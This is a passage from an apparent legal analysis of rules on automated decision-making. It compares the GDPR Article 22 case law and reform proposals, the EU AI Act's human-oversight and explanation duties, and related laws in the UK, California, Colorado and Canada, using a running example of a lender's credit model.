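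The Court also reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision would open a way around Article 22. SCHUFA would not need an exception or have to provide safeguards, and people in OQ's position could not get an explanation from the only company able to give one. The Court therefore held that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score and a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person.

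This left open whether SCHUFA had broken the law. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the Wiesbaden court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's refusal, whether an exception applied and whether SCHUFA met the other requirements. The court thought the only German law that might authorise the scoring was Paragraph 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. It had serious doubts about this law, partly because Paragraph 31 regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

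The exception for contracts is also hard for an agency to rely on, because the agency has no contract with the applicant. Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller", meaning an organisation that determines how and why it processes personal data, so an agency could argue that the lender's contract is enough. The Court did not decide this.

MediaLaws also points out that the effect of a score depends mainly on how lenders behave. Suppose an agency sells the same score to two banks. One refuses nearly everybody below a threshold, while the other treats the score as one factor among many. The agency makes an automated decision about the first bank's applicants but perhaps not about the second's, and it may not know how each bank uses the score. The agency would be wise to ask its customers, or to assume some rely on the score heavily.

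### The defence that a person signed off

A lender accused of automated decision-making can usually point to an employee who approved the refusal. SCHUFA weakens this defence by applying the legal test earlier, to the credit score itself. If the score is already an automated decision, a loan officer's later approval does not change that. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the credit agency, not just the lender.

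Much depends on what counts as drawing "strongly" on a score, and the Court gave no percentage. How often officers agree with the score is an imperfect guide, because agreement also rises with the model's accuracy. At the example lender, 90% of the model's refusals are correct, so a perfect reviewer would confirm 2,700 out of 3,000. If 99% were correct, the same reviewer would confirm 2,970. It would be strange if a score became a decision merely because it was accurate. A better test is whether the officers have other relevant information, use it, and would refuse a low-scoring applicant only if the rest of the file supported it.

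It is less clear whether the ruling covers a lender that builds its own model. The Court's answer concerns credit agencies that send scores to third parties, and it worried about a gap in protection because three parties were involved. A lender with its own model can't say that somebody else has the information. On the other hand, a score affects an applicant the same way whoever calculates it, and the Court's broad definition of a decision doesn't depend on the number of companies. It would also be odd if a lender could avoid the ruling by building its own model.

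The lender may not gain much from winning that argument. If its officers only confirm what the model suggests, an applicant can argue that the refusal itself is solely automated, without relying on SCHUFA. A court would then have to decide whether the officers' involvement was real. The likely results for different arrangements are as follows.

| How the lender refuses a loan | Likely position under Article 22 |
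|---|---|
| Its own model scores the application and the letter goes out | Applies to the refusal |
| Software combines a score with a fixed minimum income, and nobody looks | Applies to the refusal |
| Staff click "confirm" on a low score from a credit agency | Applies to the agency's score, and probably to the refusal |
| Staff click "confirm" on a low score from the lender's own model | Probably applies, but SCHUFA does not settle it |
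| A loan officer reads the file and gives the score limited weight | Probably does not apply |

### The explanation that applicants can demand

The customer who lost the €10 phone contract was in much the same position as OQ, because one company calculated the customer's creditworthiness and another refused the contract. An Austrian court had already found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to provide meaningful information about the logic involved. It was still unclear how much information the company had to give.

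In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (27 February 2025), the CJEU ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to reach an automated decision, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. It may be enough to show how far different data would have changed the result. According to the press release, the aim is to enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

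The example lender might usefully tell an applicant that the model used a monthly income of €1,900 and two missed payments, and that it would have approved the loan at an income of €2,300. An applicant who earns €2,900 would see at once that the software had misread the payslip. A list of 400 variables and their weights would give more detail about the model but probably not help the applicant find the mistake. The simpler explanation is less useful against a biased model, because applicants cannot see from their own case how the model treats other people.

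Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, as SCHUFA did. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes the solution as private (in camera) proceedings. The company gives the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides what the person may see. Trade secrecy can therefore limit what applicants learn, but a company cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming it.

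These duties give lenders another reason to say that a person made the decision. The GDPR requires information about the logic "at least" for the automated decisions that Article 22 covers, so a lender whose officers actually decide may owe less of an explanation than one that admits its decisions are automated. Without the SCHUFA ruling, a lender that relied on an agency's score could have reduced both the safeguards and the explanation it owed applicants by having an employee sign off without real review.

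### When software decides which cases people see

So far, the lender has reviewed either all its refusals or none of them. But organisations often use software to sort cases and send only some to staff. Binns and Veale (2021) identified several problems with applying Article 22 to such systems in *Is That Your Final Decision?* According to a review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, many other jurisdictions have similar default prohibitions, so the problems go beyond the GDPR.

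Suppose the lender's software refuses the 2,400 weakest applications outright and sends 600 borderline ones to loan officers. Of the 300 applications that the model would wrongly refuse, 120 are in the borderline group and 180 are among those refused outright. Even if the officers correct all 120, the whole system catches only 40% of the errors, because nobody looks at the other 180. The lender could still truthfully report that its officers catch every error they see.

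The 2,400 outright refusals are solely automated decisions and need an exception. Binns and Veale describe this as selective automation, where a system has adequate human input in general but not for some of the people it affects. Article 22 protects each individual, and an applicant gets no benefit from an officer who reads someone else's file, so the lender's argument would be weak if it claimed that the process as a whole includes human review.

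It can also be unclear which step counts as the decision. The lender's process could be described as a single lending decision made in two stages, or as a sorting decision followed by a lending decision. If only the final stage counts, a company can avoid Article 22 by automating the important step earlier and leaving a person at the end. SCHUFA, decided two years after the article was published, supports looking at the earlier stage, at least where it largely determines the outcome.

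In recruitment, an early stage can limit a reviewer who is doing a good job. If software picks 50 out of 1,000 applicants for a recruiter to read, the recruiter may choose carefully among the 50 but cannot hire any of the other 950, so the software's shortlist decides the outcome for them. It is harder to say whether the software has made the decision if it only ranks the applicants and the recruiter stops reading after 50. The software has not rejected applicant 51, and the recruiter could have kept reading, but the result for that applicant is the same.

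Binns and Veale also ask whether Article 22 requires an actual effect or only a possible one. The lender's sorting stage seriously affects the people it refuses, but it may hardly affect those it passes to an officer. If only actual effects count, the lender can't know which applicants Article 22 protects until the software has run. Counting possible effects is more workable, because the lender has to tell people about automated decision-making when it collects their data, before it knows whom it will refuse.

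A lender can deal with most of these problems by tracing every way an application can be refused and checking whether someone with the power to grant the loan assesses the application before each refusal. The lender should include fraud filters and forms that reject incomplete applications, since these may remove people before the credit model scores them.

### The proposal to change Article 22

The European Commission wants to make the exception for contracts easier to use. On 19 November 2025 it published the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify several EU laws on data, as McDermott Will & Schulte's *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* (2025) reports. A February 2026 draft from the Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate, contains the proposed wording. Article 22 would say that a decision with legal or similarly significant effects may be based solely on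 automated processing "only where" one of the three exceptions applies, and it would no longer begin with a right.

The more important change is that a decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The accompanying recital explains that a company could automate a decision even if a human could also make it. If several automated methods were equally effective, the company should use the least intrusive one.

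The Commission's stated reason is legal certainty, and the concern is reasonable. A company could have a person make almost any decision if it hired enough staff, so under a strict reading of "necessary" the exception would cover very little. Supporters in industry also see the change as a way to prevent over-reach. The applicant would keep the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision, because the proposal does not change the paragraph that contains them.

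EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. This seems overstated, since "only where" still bans every decision outside the exceptions. In another paper, EDRi warns that automation could become the default for jobs, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formal step. The warning about defaults is more persuasive, because every lender has to decide whether to grant a loan before making it, so almost any automated loan decision might qualify as necessary under the new wording.

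The example lender could then refuse all 3,000 applicants automatically and review only the cases of people who asked. If few asked, most of its mistakes would remain uncorrected. The lender would no longer have to explain why it could not employ three people to review the other cases.

The member states were unenthusiastic about the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first compromise text appeared to have dropped it. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) lists the GDPR amendments that remained in the presidency's latest compromise in June, and none of them changes the rules on automated decisions. The presidency argued that simplification should not substantively revise the GDPR's core principles.

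The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The June list is good evidence that the Council wants to leave Article 22 unchanged, but it describes an earlier draft, so anyone advising a lender should check the 179-page October text.

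The European Parliament's industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal. Their joint draft report of June 2026 largely kept the safeguards on automated decision-making from an earlier civil liberties text, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But Parliament as a whole still had no position in late October (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026).

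Parliament expects to adopt one in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. Cornelißen (2026) warns in *Daten-Omnibus* that every line could still change before the institutions agree. Until a new law takes effect, the existing Article 22 applies, and a lender that relies on the contract exception must still show that its automated decisions are necessary.

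## Meeting the EU AI Act's human oversight duties

The EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, and requires organisations that use these systems to assign that oversight to people who can do it. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Act does not generally forbid automated decisions. Most of these oversight duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

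Suppose the example lender buys its credit model and sends all 3,000 refusals automatically, while a trained supervisor monitors the system and can reverse any refusal. This could satisfy the AI Act, but it would breach Article 22 unless an exception applied. If loan officers instead read every file and made the decisions themselves, Article 22 probably wouldn't apply. The vendor could still breach the AI Act, for example by not telling the lender that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants.

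The Act calls the vendor the provider and the lender the deployer. A lender that builds its own model has both sets of duties. So does one that uses a general-purpose chatbot to assess creditworthiness, because an organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider. Under a 2026 amendment, set out in the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the chatbot's maker must then tell the lender about known limitations and failure modes. The maker can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

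### Which decisions about people are high-risk

Some high-risk systems are safety components of regulated products, such as the AI in robot-assisted surgery. Most decisions about people come under a separate list of uses, which the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* reproduces. The list includes systems that select job applicants, determine admission to schools and universities, assess eligibility for essential public benefits, evaluate creditworthiness, or price life and health insurance. It also covers some uses in policing, migration and the courts.

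The list covers types of use, regardless of how badly a particular decision affects someone. A credit check for a €10 phone contract therefore involves a high-risk system, whereas Article 22 would apply only if being refused the contract had a significant effect on the person. Car insurance pricing is not on the list, even though a high premium could stop someone from driving to work.

These rules do not cover all software that rejects people. Annex III excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the lender's fraud filter may not be high-risk even if it rejects applicants before the credit model scores them. A spreadsheet that rejects applicants using a fixed rule about income is probably not AI. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* notes that the Act does not cover every automated decision-making system. Article 22 of the GDPR can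 apply to both the filter and the spreadsheet.

### The exemption for preparatory tasks

A system used for a purpose on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The European Commission's *Article 6* contains the conditions. The system must be intended to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications
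- improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating or indexing documents.

However, a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Credit scoring is a form of profiling, so the exemption does not cover the lender's model. A credit agency also could not avoid the rules by arguing, as SCHUFA did under the GDPR, that its customers make the decisions.

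Software that only copies figures from payslips into a form could be exempt from the Act's oversight duties, because it does not evaluate anyone. It could still lead a lender to wrongly refuse a loan by reading €2,900 as €1,900, so the lender would be wise to check a sample of the software's readings, even if the Act doesn't require this.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies. *Article 6 classification rules for high risk AI systems* requires it to document its assessment before selling the system, register the system, and show the assessment to national authorities on request. A lender offered an "exempt" tool should ask to see the assessment too. If the tool ranks applicants, the exemption probably doesn't apply.

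### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the main oversight rule. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

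Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. If the provider explains that the model's training data included few self-employed people, an officer can check refusals of self-employed applicants more carefully. Knowing that 90% of the model's refusals are correct helps little, because it doesn't show which ones to doubt. To monitor the system, someone also needs to track figures over time and look for changes such as a sudden rise in refusals after an update.

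The provider must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as one of simple notification. A line on the login screen warning officers not to trust the model too much would arguably meet the literal wording. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should not be enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and a warning that changes nothing does not contribute to it. Theirs is the better reading, although it leaves providers unsure how much they must do. Providers could also overdo the warnings, since a screen that casts doubt on every score might lead officers to overturn correct refusals and leave the lender with the cost of the bad loans.

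Interpreting an output correctly can be hard. A score of 540 means little to an officer who doesn't know whether it predicts missed payments or ranks applicants against one another. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment example in which the provider treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is unfair by the provider's measure, but inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. The overseer has to consider the actual candidates and EU discrimination law, which relies more on context than on a fixed percentage.

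Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system, "in any particular situation". A review screen that offers only a "confirm" button would not comply. The supervisor does not have to look at all 3,000 automatic refusals, but must be able to reverse any of them, which may mean reopening an application after the refusal letter has gone out.

Finally, someone must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, and the system must halt in a safe state. For a lender, that probably means applications wait for an officer. Refusing every pending application when the system stops would not be safe. A lender that receives more than 300 applications a day also needs a plan for the backlog, or staff will be reluctant to stop the system.

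### Controls that nobody has time to use

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Good oversight depends on both companies. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that automation bias can result from workload, tiredness, task complexity and screen design. The provider designs the screen, but the lender decides how many files each officer receives. Yet Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias, and Article 26 does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap by reading the two articles together, so that deployers must also address the causes they control.

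Suppose the vendor supplies an excellent review screen that displays the reasons for each score and a warning against over-reliance, and has working override and stop buttons. In the vendor's tests, officers use it well when they spend ten minutes on each file. The lender then gives all 3,000 refusals to one trained officer with 80 hours a month to review them, or 96 seconds per file, which is barely enough time to open the payslips. The vendor has arguably met its duties and the officer has full authority to override the model, but most of the 300 people wrongly refused will probably still get a refusal letter.

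Whether the lender has broken the law depends largely on what "support" means. Article 26 does not mention time, and it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. But that freedom is for implementing the oversight measures the provider has indicated. It would be odd if it allowed staffing that made those measures useless, so "support" should include enough time to read the file.

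Providers could state a workload limit in their instructions, such as six files an hour. The lender would then need about three officers to review its refusals. But a provider has a commercial reason not to state a limit, because a model that needs three officers costs more to run than a rival's that seems to need one. A common standard that required every provider to state a limit would remove that disadvantage.

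Many deployers may not have thought about workload. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can identify the overseer, but it doesn't show whether that person has 96 seconds or ten minutes for each file.

The system's logs may be better evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. They consider expert testimony the only viable way to prove automation bias at present, since a single wrong decision proves little and recreating the process as an experiment would probably cost too much. Deployers must normally keep any logs they control for at least six months, but disputes can last longer. In the SCHUFA case, the data protection commissioner took more than a year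 to reject OQ's complaint. A lender that wants to be able to defend its reviews should consider keeping the relevant logs for longer, as far as data protection law allows.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, but it still needs competent overseers.

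The 2026 amendments softened a separate duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still have the "necessary" competence and training. Companies that breach the oversight duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

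### Where the Act forbids relying on AI alone

A few of the Act's rules resemble a sole-determinant rule. One concerns remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, usually without their active involvement. A stadium might use it to compare visitors' faces with photographs of banned fans. Under Article 14, the stadium may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rest of Article 14 does not require people to confirm each result before it is used.

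The word "separately" is important. If each checker misses one false match in five and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25. If the second checker simply copies the first, they will still miss one in five. The real figure is likely to fall between these, because a close lookalike may fool both checkers.

EU or national law can drop the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the check disproportionate. A false match can do great harm in these areas. When police use a biometric system to search for someone in recorded material, Article 26 still bars them from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect "based solely on the output" of that system. A single officer who agrees that two faces look alike adds little to the match. It would be safer to require separate evidence, such as proof that the suspect was in the area.

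Article 5 goes further and bans some crime prediction. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers AI that assesses or predicts the risk that someone will commit a crime, based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. The Act's recitals mention characteristics such as nationality, place of residence, number of children and level of debt. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

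In Article 5 of the AI Act, "solely" describes the evidence behind a crime prediction. Real human involvement can take a decision outside the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR, but careful review by a police officer does not exempt a prediction based only on someone's debts and address from Article 5. Some room for evasion remains, because a police force could add a weak fact and argue that the prediction no longer rests solely on a profile. The exception for objective facts linked to a crime suggests that authorities should treat this argument with suspicion.

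### The right to an explanation

The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions under the GDPR. Article 86 of the AI Act can also help a loan applicant when a loan officer made the decision after reading the file alongside a credit score. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right to an explanation covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if they are not solely automated. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

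The deployer must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A lender might tell an applicant that their score fell below the usual threshold, that an officer then examined their payslips, and that the application was refused mainly because of two missed payments. Deployers must also tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, even if those people don't ask.

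An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it is secondary to the GDPR right. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant refused by an automated decision would normally rely on the GDPR. But the GDPR right is weakest where a person made the decision with help from AI, so Article 86 could add most in those cases, unless consumer credit law already entitles the applicant to an explanation.

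A greater weakness is that Article 86 gives no right to a new decision or a human reviewer. The European consumer organisation BEUC therefore insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must let consumers challenge decisions effectively. A lender can provide such an explanation only if it understands the score, so a lender that buys its model should require the vendor to supply the necessary information.

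### Application dates, guidelines and standards

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's timetable and has been in force since 27 July 2026. According to its recitals, the EU delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation is separate from the proposal to amend Article 22 of the GDPR.

| Rule | Applies from |
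|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, but perhaps with no practical effect yet |
| Oversight duties for uses in Annex III, such as credit and recruitment (Articles 14 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

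Older private-sector systems may never be subject to the oversight duties. The duties apply to a model that a provider puts on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The provider can also sell further copies of the unchanged model. A lender could therefore buy a credit model in November 2027 and never come under Articles 14 and 26. Credit models usually need retraining as the economy changes, but the recital explaining this rule does not specify whether retraining alone counts as a significant design change.

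The same rule makes it unclear how far Article 86 applies. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the article's starting date as 2 August 2026, which the Omnibus did not postpone, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Every credit model now in use also predates the cut-off, so on a literal reading its users have no duties under Article 86 unless the model changes significantly after that date. A lender would still be sensible to answer a request for an explanation, especially since the GDPR may require one.

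Official guidance is incomplete. The European Commission was due to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared only in May. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, note that the draft covers only whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on complying with the duties will follow. The consultation was due to close on 23 June, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* later gave the date as 23 July, with formal adoption still to come. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, and these would be a good place to explain whether "support" includes time.

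Technical standards are further behind. A provider that follows a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had by then published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, so there was no harmonised standard on human oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier want future standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias, which would give providers more specific guidance than the word "aware".

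Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has written a guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*. It may help providers prepare, but following it does not create the presumption of conformity that comes from following a harmonised standard. A provider without a harmonised standard to follow needs its own evidence that people can oversee the system effectively. For a lending system, the most useful evidence would come from tests in which loan officers review as many files, with as much time for each, as they will at work.

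## Choosing the words of the rule

A sole-determinant rule needs a trigger, the words that determine which decisions it covers. Lawmakers have tried several. The GDPR covers "solely" automated decisions, and the UK covers decisions without "meaningful human involvement". California regulates technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Colorado first covered AI that is a "substantial factor" in a decision, then replaced that law with one covering AI that "materially influences" a decision. Canada's federal government and some US states require a human to make certain decisions.

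A single refusal by the example lender shows how these triggers differ. The model recommends refusal, a clerk looks at the screen for ten seconds and clicks "confirm" without opening the file, and the letter goes out. Confirming all 3,000 refusals this way takes just over eight hours a month, whereas spending ten minutes on each file would take 500 hours. If the click is enough to avoid the rule, the lender can avoid it in less than 2% of the time a real review would take.

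### "Solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has bound companies and public bodies since May 2018, bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" unless an exception applies. The obvious way for a lender to avoid needing an exception is to have a clerk click to approve each automated decision. A court would probably disregard the click, but the article doesn't specify how much a person must do. A lender that wants to believe its clerk is enough can point to the ordinary meaning of "solely".

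Brazil's 2018 data protection law also uses "solely", but gives people a right to request a review of the decision instead of banning it. The original text required a natural person to do the review, but a provisional measure deleted that requirement before the law took effect. Congress tried to restore a version of it in 2019, but the president vetoed the change, arguing that human review would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and affect credit risk analysis. A Brazilian lender can therefore respond to a request for review by running the application through software again.

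Since March 2024, South Korea has let people refuse fully automated decisions that significantly affect their rights or duties. But this right does not apply if the decision rests on consent, a contract or a legal provision, so a loan applicant may be entitled only to an explanation. A separate Korean law, in force since January 2026, requires human supervision of high-impact AI, including AI that screens loans. As with the EU AI Act, whether this law applies depends on what the system is for, so a lender cannot avoid it by adding a clerk to the process.

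### No "meaningful human involvement"

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* adds the missing test by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Credit scoring is profiling, so the lender would struggle to show that its clerk's ten-second review was meaningful.

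The change took full effect on 5 February 2026 and binds the same kinds of organisation as the GDPR, but restricts them much less. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The lender may now refuse all 3,000 applicants automatically, as long as it tells them about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It still may not automate decisions based "entirely or partly" on sensitive data, such as health or trade union membership, unless it meets strict conditions. The word "partly" could extend this ban to a model that uses bank statements showing union dues, even if the dues barely affect the score.

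In its *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, the campaign group Public Law Project objected that, except where sensitive data is used, the change would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. This is a real loss for applicants who never ask for a review. But a lender that is allowed to automate openly has less reason to employ a clerk to disguise its automated decisions, because the clerk would save it only the cost of the safeguards.

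With Parliament's approval, ministers can also define by regulation when human involvement is or is not meaningful. They could exclude any review that takes less than a minute, or declare that a trained employee's sign-off is always enough. A drafter who leaves the definition to ministers should expect lobbying for both stricter and looser definitions.

The same Act has a different test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The lender's clerk has that opportunity but doesn't use it, so the same click would count as human involvement under the intelligence services' test but not under the test that applies to a bank.

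LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, points out that human review has two roles in UK law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations must also provide it. A drafter needs to distinguish these roles. The rule may not apply if an officer examines the file before a refusal, whereas reconsidering the refusal afterwards is a safeguard that the rule requires.

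### Technology that "substantially replaces" people

California's privacy regulations cover technology that uses personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) reports. The regulations define "substantially replace" as using the output to make a decision without human involvement, so the rule is nearly as narrow as one that says "solely", even though "substantially" suggests a broad one. The clerk would not count as involved, because the reviewer must analyse other relevant information as well as the output.

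The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its wording with each draft. An early text included technology used to "facilitate human decisionmaking", which would have covered a score that a loan officer sees while reading an applicant's payslips. The formal proposal of November 2024 covered technology that "substantially" facilitated a human decision. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the agency said it changed "facilitate" to "replace" to focus on higher-risk uses and make the rules easier for businesses to implement.

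Businesses had pressed for this. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), argued that the earlier draft exceeded the agency's authority and interfered with the legislature's and governor's work on the subject. According to the news site StateScoop, Governor Gavin Newsom also urged the agency not to overregulate the AI market.

California approved the final regulations in September 2025, and businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions by 1 January 2027. The rules bind larger for-profit businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people's finances, housing, education, work or healthcare. A covered business must assess the risks, notify people before using the technology and explain its logic on request. It must also let people opt out, unless an exception applies, such as the one for businesses that let people appeal to a human. The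 example lender might have to do little of this for its applicants, though. California's privacy law exempts much of the data in consumer loan applications because a federal financial privacy law already covers it.

Other businesses can avoid the rule by adding enough human involvement. The law firm Ogletree Deakins advises employers that they can use these tools without triggering the definition and so avoid the "burdensome compliance activities". An employer that follows this advice properly will have someone assess each case. But if it only has a clerk approve the tool's results, its applicants will not receive the notice that might have prompted them to ask questions.

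### From "substantial factor" to "materially influences"

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have covered far more decisions. It defined a "substantial factor" as one that was generated by AI, assisted in making a consequential decision and could alter the outcome. The lender's score would meet this definition whether the clerk spent ten seconds or an hour on the file. Organisations using such systems would have had to carry out impact assessments, run a risk management programme and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

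The Act never took effect. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026 and then replaced it in May. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared the Act would deter companies from doing business in the state. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also mentions federal efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules.

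The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in areas such as lending, jobs, housing or public benefits. The output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. The law firm ZwillGen says the old test required only that the AI could affect the outcome. Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* adds that the new law drops the old exemptions for some federally regulated entities, so more lenders may be covered.

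The duties are lighter than those in the 2024 Act. The lender must give notice that it uses the technology and, within 30 days of a refusal, explain the technology's role. Refused applicants can correct wrong data and request meaningful human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting.

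Unlike California, Colorado does not automatically exclude decisions that a person has reviewed. Human review is mainly something the lender owes the applicant, so adding a clerk does little to exempt a decision from the law. ZwillGen thinks a company might still escape the law if someone reviews every output alongside the relevant inputs and exercises independent judgment. How easily it can do so may depend on the attorney general, who can, but need not, adopt rules clarifying "materially influence".

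The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of such a rule in August. Under Standard 1, a factor falls outside the rule only if its impact is trifling, trivial or incidental. Under Standard 2, it falls outside the rule if it is not a substantial factor, and evidence that other information played a significantly larger role can help to show this. Both versions presume material influence if the decision-maker saw a score about the applicant and the decision matched it, as in the clerk's refusal.

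The two versions could treat a careful loan officer's decision differently. Suppose the officer spends ten minutes on the file with the score visible and refuses the loan mainly because of two missed payments. Under Standard 2, the lender can rebut the presumption by showing that a knowledgeable officer with authority to decide reviewed substantial other information, which brings back much of California's test. Under Standard 1, the lender would probably still be covered by the rule, because a score the officer considered is rarely trivial.

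A lender can avoid Standard 1 if the officer records an independent judgment before seeing the score. This is a much better incentive than the one "solely" creates, because the lender has to change how it reviews files rather than just add a signature. The lender can also avoid the standard by consistently applying a documented, fixed cut-off. This is less welcome, because a lender could argue that its minimum income rule decided the case even if the software had misread the payslip.

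The Senate's May 2026 text also excludes fraud prevention and tools that only organise or present information for human review, so the lender's fraud filter could reject an applicant without triggering the rules.

The department published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the law itself.

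### A decision that a human must make

A drafter can require a human to decide, instead of regulating decisions that lack human involvement. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making does this for federal departments. A department completes a questionnaire that assigns each system one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse, the final decision "must be made by a human". Software may decide alone at the two lower levels.

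The directive also covers systems that only assist officials, so a department can't avoid it by adding a clerk. But the Canadian wording is too easy to satisfy. Under the same rule, the lender could say that its clerk is human and took the final step. The better reply is that confirming a decision isn't making one, but the rule would be stronger if it specified what the person must do. A department also has an incentive to answer the questionnaire in a way that lowers the impact level.

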